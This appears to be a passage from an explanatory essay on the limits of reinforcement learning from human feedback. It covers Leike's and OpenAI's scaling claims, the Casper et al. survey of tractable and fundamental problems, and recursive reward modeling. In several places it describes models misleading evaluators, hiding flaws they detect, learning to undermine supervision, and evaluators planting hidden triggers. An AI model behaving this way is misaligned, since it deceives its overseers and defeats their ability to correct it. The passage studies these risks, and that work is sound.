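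The smaller goal still requires that people can evaluate alignment research more easily than they can produce it. As evidence, Leike cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which different committees reviewed the same papers. A paper might take more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept it. But if a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so 77% is only about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Reviewers who agree can also both be wrong. Leike conceded that work designed to deceive might be much harder to evaluate, and that any measure of research quality becomes unreliable if researchers optimize for it too hard.

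In 2023, Leike and OpenAI put more emphasis on RLHF's limits. Leike opened *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), a February talk on how to scale RLHF, by saying that he had ideas to discuss, not solutions. In July, he and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that current techniques such as RLHF "will not scale to superintelligence". They called for scientific and technical breakthroughs, set a goal of solving the core problem within four years, and promised the effort a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured so far.

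This is hard to reconcile fully with the claim, eleven months earlier, that fundamentally new ideas probably wouldn't be needed. Part of the difference is that the earlier claim was about building a useful research assistant and the later one was about superintelligence. But the 2023 plan also started with an automated alignment researcher, and its first requirement was a new training method that scales.

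Leike explained the problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast about two weeks later. "We fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale", he said, because people don't get better at judging AI systems as the systems improve. He also pointed out that RLHF trains a system to avoid mistakes that people would find. The system might learn to avoid only those, whereas developers want it to avoid anything it knows to be a mistake. He still thought the whole plan was "pretty likely" to work.

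RLHF's originators saw it as insufficient on its own, and several said so publicly before ChatGPT. The more questionable promises concerned RLHF combined with AI-assisted evaluation. Leike was confident that this combination would be enough, but nearly all his evidence came from tasks that people could already judge.

### How much does "baseline" concede?

The originators mostly explained the limits of RLHF by the limits of human judgment. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a much longer list of problems. They call a problem tractable if better methods could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Their survey describes 23 problems:

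| Part of RLHF | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Training the reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Training the policy | 4 | 2 |
| Training both together | 2 | 0 |

One tractable problem is sabotage by an evaluator. Someone who chats freely with a model could plant a hidden trigger by preferring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears. Another is the influence of the pretrained model. If that model associates confident language with correct answers, the reward model may learn to reward confidence. Christian's team later found that more comparisons usually reduced what a reward model inherits from its pretrained model, which supports calling this problem tractable.

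A fundamental problem is that comparisons don't record how much better one option is. Casper and colleagues imagine an action A that evaluators always recognize as worth 1, and an action B that is worth 10 but looks worthless to them 60% of the time. B's apparent value still averages 4, but evaluators choose A in 60% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More comparisons of the same kind would make this wrong ranking more certain.

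The survey also lists people's difficulty in judging hard tasks as a fundamental problem. In one experiment it cites, evaluators had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed over half of the critical errors.

OpenAI's main explanation of why RLHF won't scale covers two of the survey's ten fundamental problems: people can't evaluate difficult work well, and models can mislead them. Debate and recursive reward modeling address these two directly. They would do much less about the problem of using a single reward function to represent people who disagree, which lets the majority's preferences win. They also wouldn't stop a policy from learning the wrong goal from correct rewards. Christiano's worry about treacherous turns is closer to this last problem, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its 2023 announcement that models might generalize badly in deployment or learn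 to undermine their supervision. The method the survey describes therefore has much more wrong with it than a baseline that lacks only better judges.

The line between tractable and fundamental problems depends partly on what counts as RLHF. Buck Shlegeris used the term in 2022 for reinforcement learning on any overseer's evaluations, whether or not the overseer has help from AI. By his definition, a person who judges with an AI assistant is still doing RLHF, so the difficulty of evaluation might count as tractable. Casper and colleagues call the distinction between tractable and fundamental soft. Whether an assistant would help people catch the errors does not depend on how RLHF is defined.

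They recommend combining several safety measures that fail in different ways, but admit that this is difficult because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods. For example, RLHF's intended successors reuse a learned reward, so they can inherit its errors. Wei Dai had a similar concern about the alignment agendas of 2018, which he called correlated.

### What became of the successors?

By August 2022, OpenAI had built small versions of recursive reward modeling. In one, a model summarized a book's chapters to help people judge a summary of the whole book. This model was much like the assistant for a fantasy novelist in the 2018 agenda. Another model searched the web and supplied quotations so that people could check facts.

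The clearest measured benefit came from a model that summarized texts in response to questions and then wrote critical comments on its own summaries. With the comments, people found 50% more flaws on average. The comments also helped with summaries that other people had deliberately made plausible but wrong. If people alone caught 45% of the serious errors, for example, a 50% improvement would bring this to about 68%, and almost a third would still get through.

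Leike called the result surprisingly strong, given that the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. It therefore provides little evidence about work that people can't judge at all. The team also compared the model's ability to recognize a flawed answer with its ability to describe the flaw. A large gap would mean that the model could detect flaws it wasn't reporting. The gap was small, but it didn't shrink as models grew, which worried Leike.

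These methods were still research at the time. In August 2022, OpenAI said that RLHF was its main technique for aligning its deployed models, and that recursive reward modeling was the main direction of its work on assisted evaluation. Leike again described RLHF as the popular method in his 2023 interview. AI feedback and reward models that write critiques have since become common, and they also use language models for evaluation. But in many of these systems the model replaces the human judge, whereas debate and recursive reward modeling were meant to leave the decision to a person.

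Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the superalignment team before its four years were up. Leike went to Anthropic, where he leads a team whose work includes scalable oversight. That July, in a talk called *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he contrasted scalable oversight with relying on a model to generalize from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. He called the extreme version of the latter, in which developers collect a lot of human feedback and hope for the best, "the RLHF YOLO story".

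The talk also describes why it is hard to tell whether any of these methods work. Researchers can check an assisted judgment against what happens, or pay a more expert person for a better one. But eventually there will be no better expert to pay, and for some questions, such as whether an AI agent's actions will harm someone, Leike didn't want to find the answer by letting the agent act.
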